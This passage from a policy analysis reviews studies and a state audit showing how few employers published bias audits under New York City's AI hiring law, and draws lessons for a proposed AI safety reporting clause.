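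Most of these employers recruit Cornell graduates, so the result may not hold for restaurants or warehouses. The researchers also drew their sample from a list that included employers whose audits they had already found, so the share among similar employers was probably lower.

Nobody outside these companies knows how many of them used a covered tool, so the 5% isn't a compliance rate. An employer that posts no audit might not use such a tool, might believe its tool is exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. The public can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

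*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search that didn't find many more. The researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track job applicants, though not all of it makes decisions that the law covers. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, even though an audit expires after a year.

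Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from what they counted. Wright and colleagues counted impact ratios and found that only nine of 386 (2.3%) were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found at least one such ratio in 53% of them. A full audit contains 23 ratios, and if each had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would include at least one. An official could therefore describe much the same results as 98% satisfactory or as troubling in nearly half of audits. A law on AI safety should specify which figure its regulator reports.

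Many of the audits were also poor. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Some auditors used invented test data, and in at least one case a random number generator produced the applicants' scores.

In 83% of audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was missing. The department's example has 250 such applicants. If they were all Native American or Alaska Native, that group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 6% to 92%, depending on how many of the 250 the tool selected. Its impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1, the ratio of the most selected group. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how far a published ratio can be from the true one when it leaves out many applicants. AI developers can avoid this problem by testing with invented users, whose group the tester chooses.

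### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to send the complaint to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which carries out many of the bias audits.

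The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results. The department's reviewers hadn't used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so neither review covered employers that hadn't published one.

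The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first claim is weak, because the department's hotline loses most complaints, so it would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to track complaints properly and to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to find out why it received so few complaints, to set up a way of finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

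The city has since become more ambitious. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Repeating the Cornell search would show whether any of this has led more employers to publish.

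### Why so few audits appeared

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human's conclusion. As a result, two employers can use identical software and only one may have to publish audit results. When Consumer Reports emailed employers for Wright and colleagues, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Some were probably right, but an employer that wants to avoid an audit can say that the score was one factor among several, and applicants can't check.

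Relying on complaints made this worse, because applicants who never received a notice probably don't know that software rejected them and so wouldn't know to complain. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

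Publishing a bad result also carries a legal risk, because an applicant could use a ratio of 0.75 as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, which reduces the risk from those agencies but not from private lawsuits. The city enforced Local Law 144 so little that an employer with a bad ratio may well have been safer breaking the law than obeying it.

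### What would carry over to AI safety reporting

Doubt about who the rule covers should matter much less for the leading AI developers. There are few of them and they announce their models publicly, so an attorney general could list every model and see which results were missing. Under the model clause, a developer that leaves out a user group must publish its reasons, so it couldn't quietly decide that the rule didn't apply.

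New York's problem could return in the less visible parts of the market. The clause applies to developers with more than one million monthly users in the state. Outsiders usually can't check that number, so the attorney general would need the power to demand it. Companion apps also far outnumber frontier developers, and a company that builds one on someone else's model might argue that it isn't the developer. The clause also requires new results for a "substantially changed version", but a developer could avoid this by calling a large update a small one. One solution is to require new results whenever the developer gives a model a new name or version number.

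The clause avoids another weakness of the New York law by placing the duty on the company that has the model. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely leave the auditor to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. That is difficult when the auditor's client is an employer that only leases the software. A developer can run the tests on its own model, and the evaluator in paragraph 8 has a legal right to repeat them.

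With so few developers to watch, a regulator wouldn't need to wait for complaints. It would still have to read the results closely, because the Comptroller's findings show that a regulator who only counted published audits would have recorded all 32 companies as compliant. New York's law is stricter on paper than the model clause because it forbids employers to use an unaudited tool, but that ban can't have much effect if nobody checks which tools employers use.

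Fear of lawsuits would also affect AI safety reporting, perhaps more strongly. Families have already sued AI companies over suicides, and their lawyers would quote a developer's published rate of unsafe replies to teenagers. The clause's fine of $50,000 a day is 33 times New York's maximum for a single violation, but a developer might still fear a large damages award more. Since a missing result would be obvious, such a developer would be more likely to make its test easier than to publish nothing. The outside reruns are the main protection against that.

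A legislature could also reduce the fear directly. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered employers a safe harbour (protection from liability) for audits they publish under a local law. An AI law could provide that publishing an accurate rate is not in itself an admission of fault. The protection shouldn't go much further, because a family should be able to sue a developer that knew of a danger and did nothing. That limit would be hard to set, since the published rate may be the best evidence of what the developer knew.

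Gerchick and colleagues' main practical recommendation is that companies send every audit to the enforcing agency in a standard format, and that the agency post them all in one place. This would be easy to adopt. In New York, some employers and auditors replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, and the old results would have been lost if the researchers hadn't saved copies. The model clause requires developers to publish their results but doesn't specify where. It should require them to file a copy with the attorney general, who would keep every version online.
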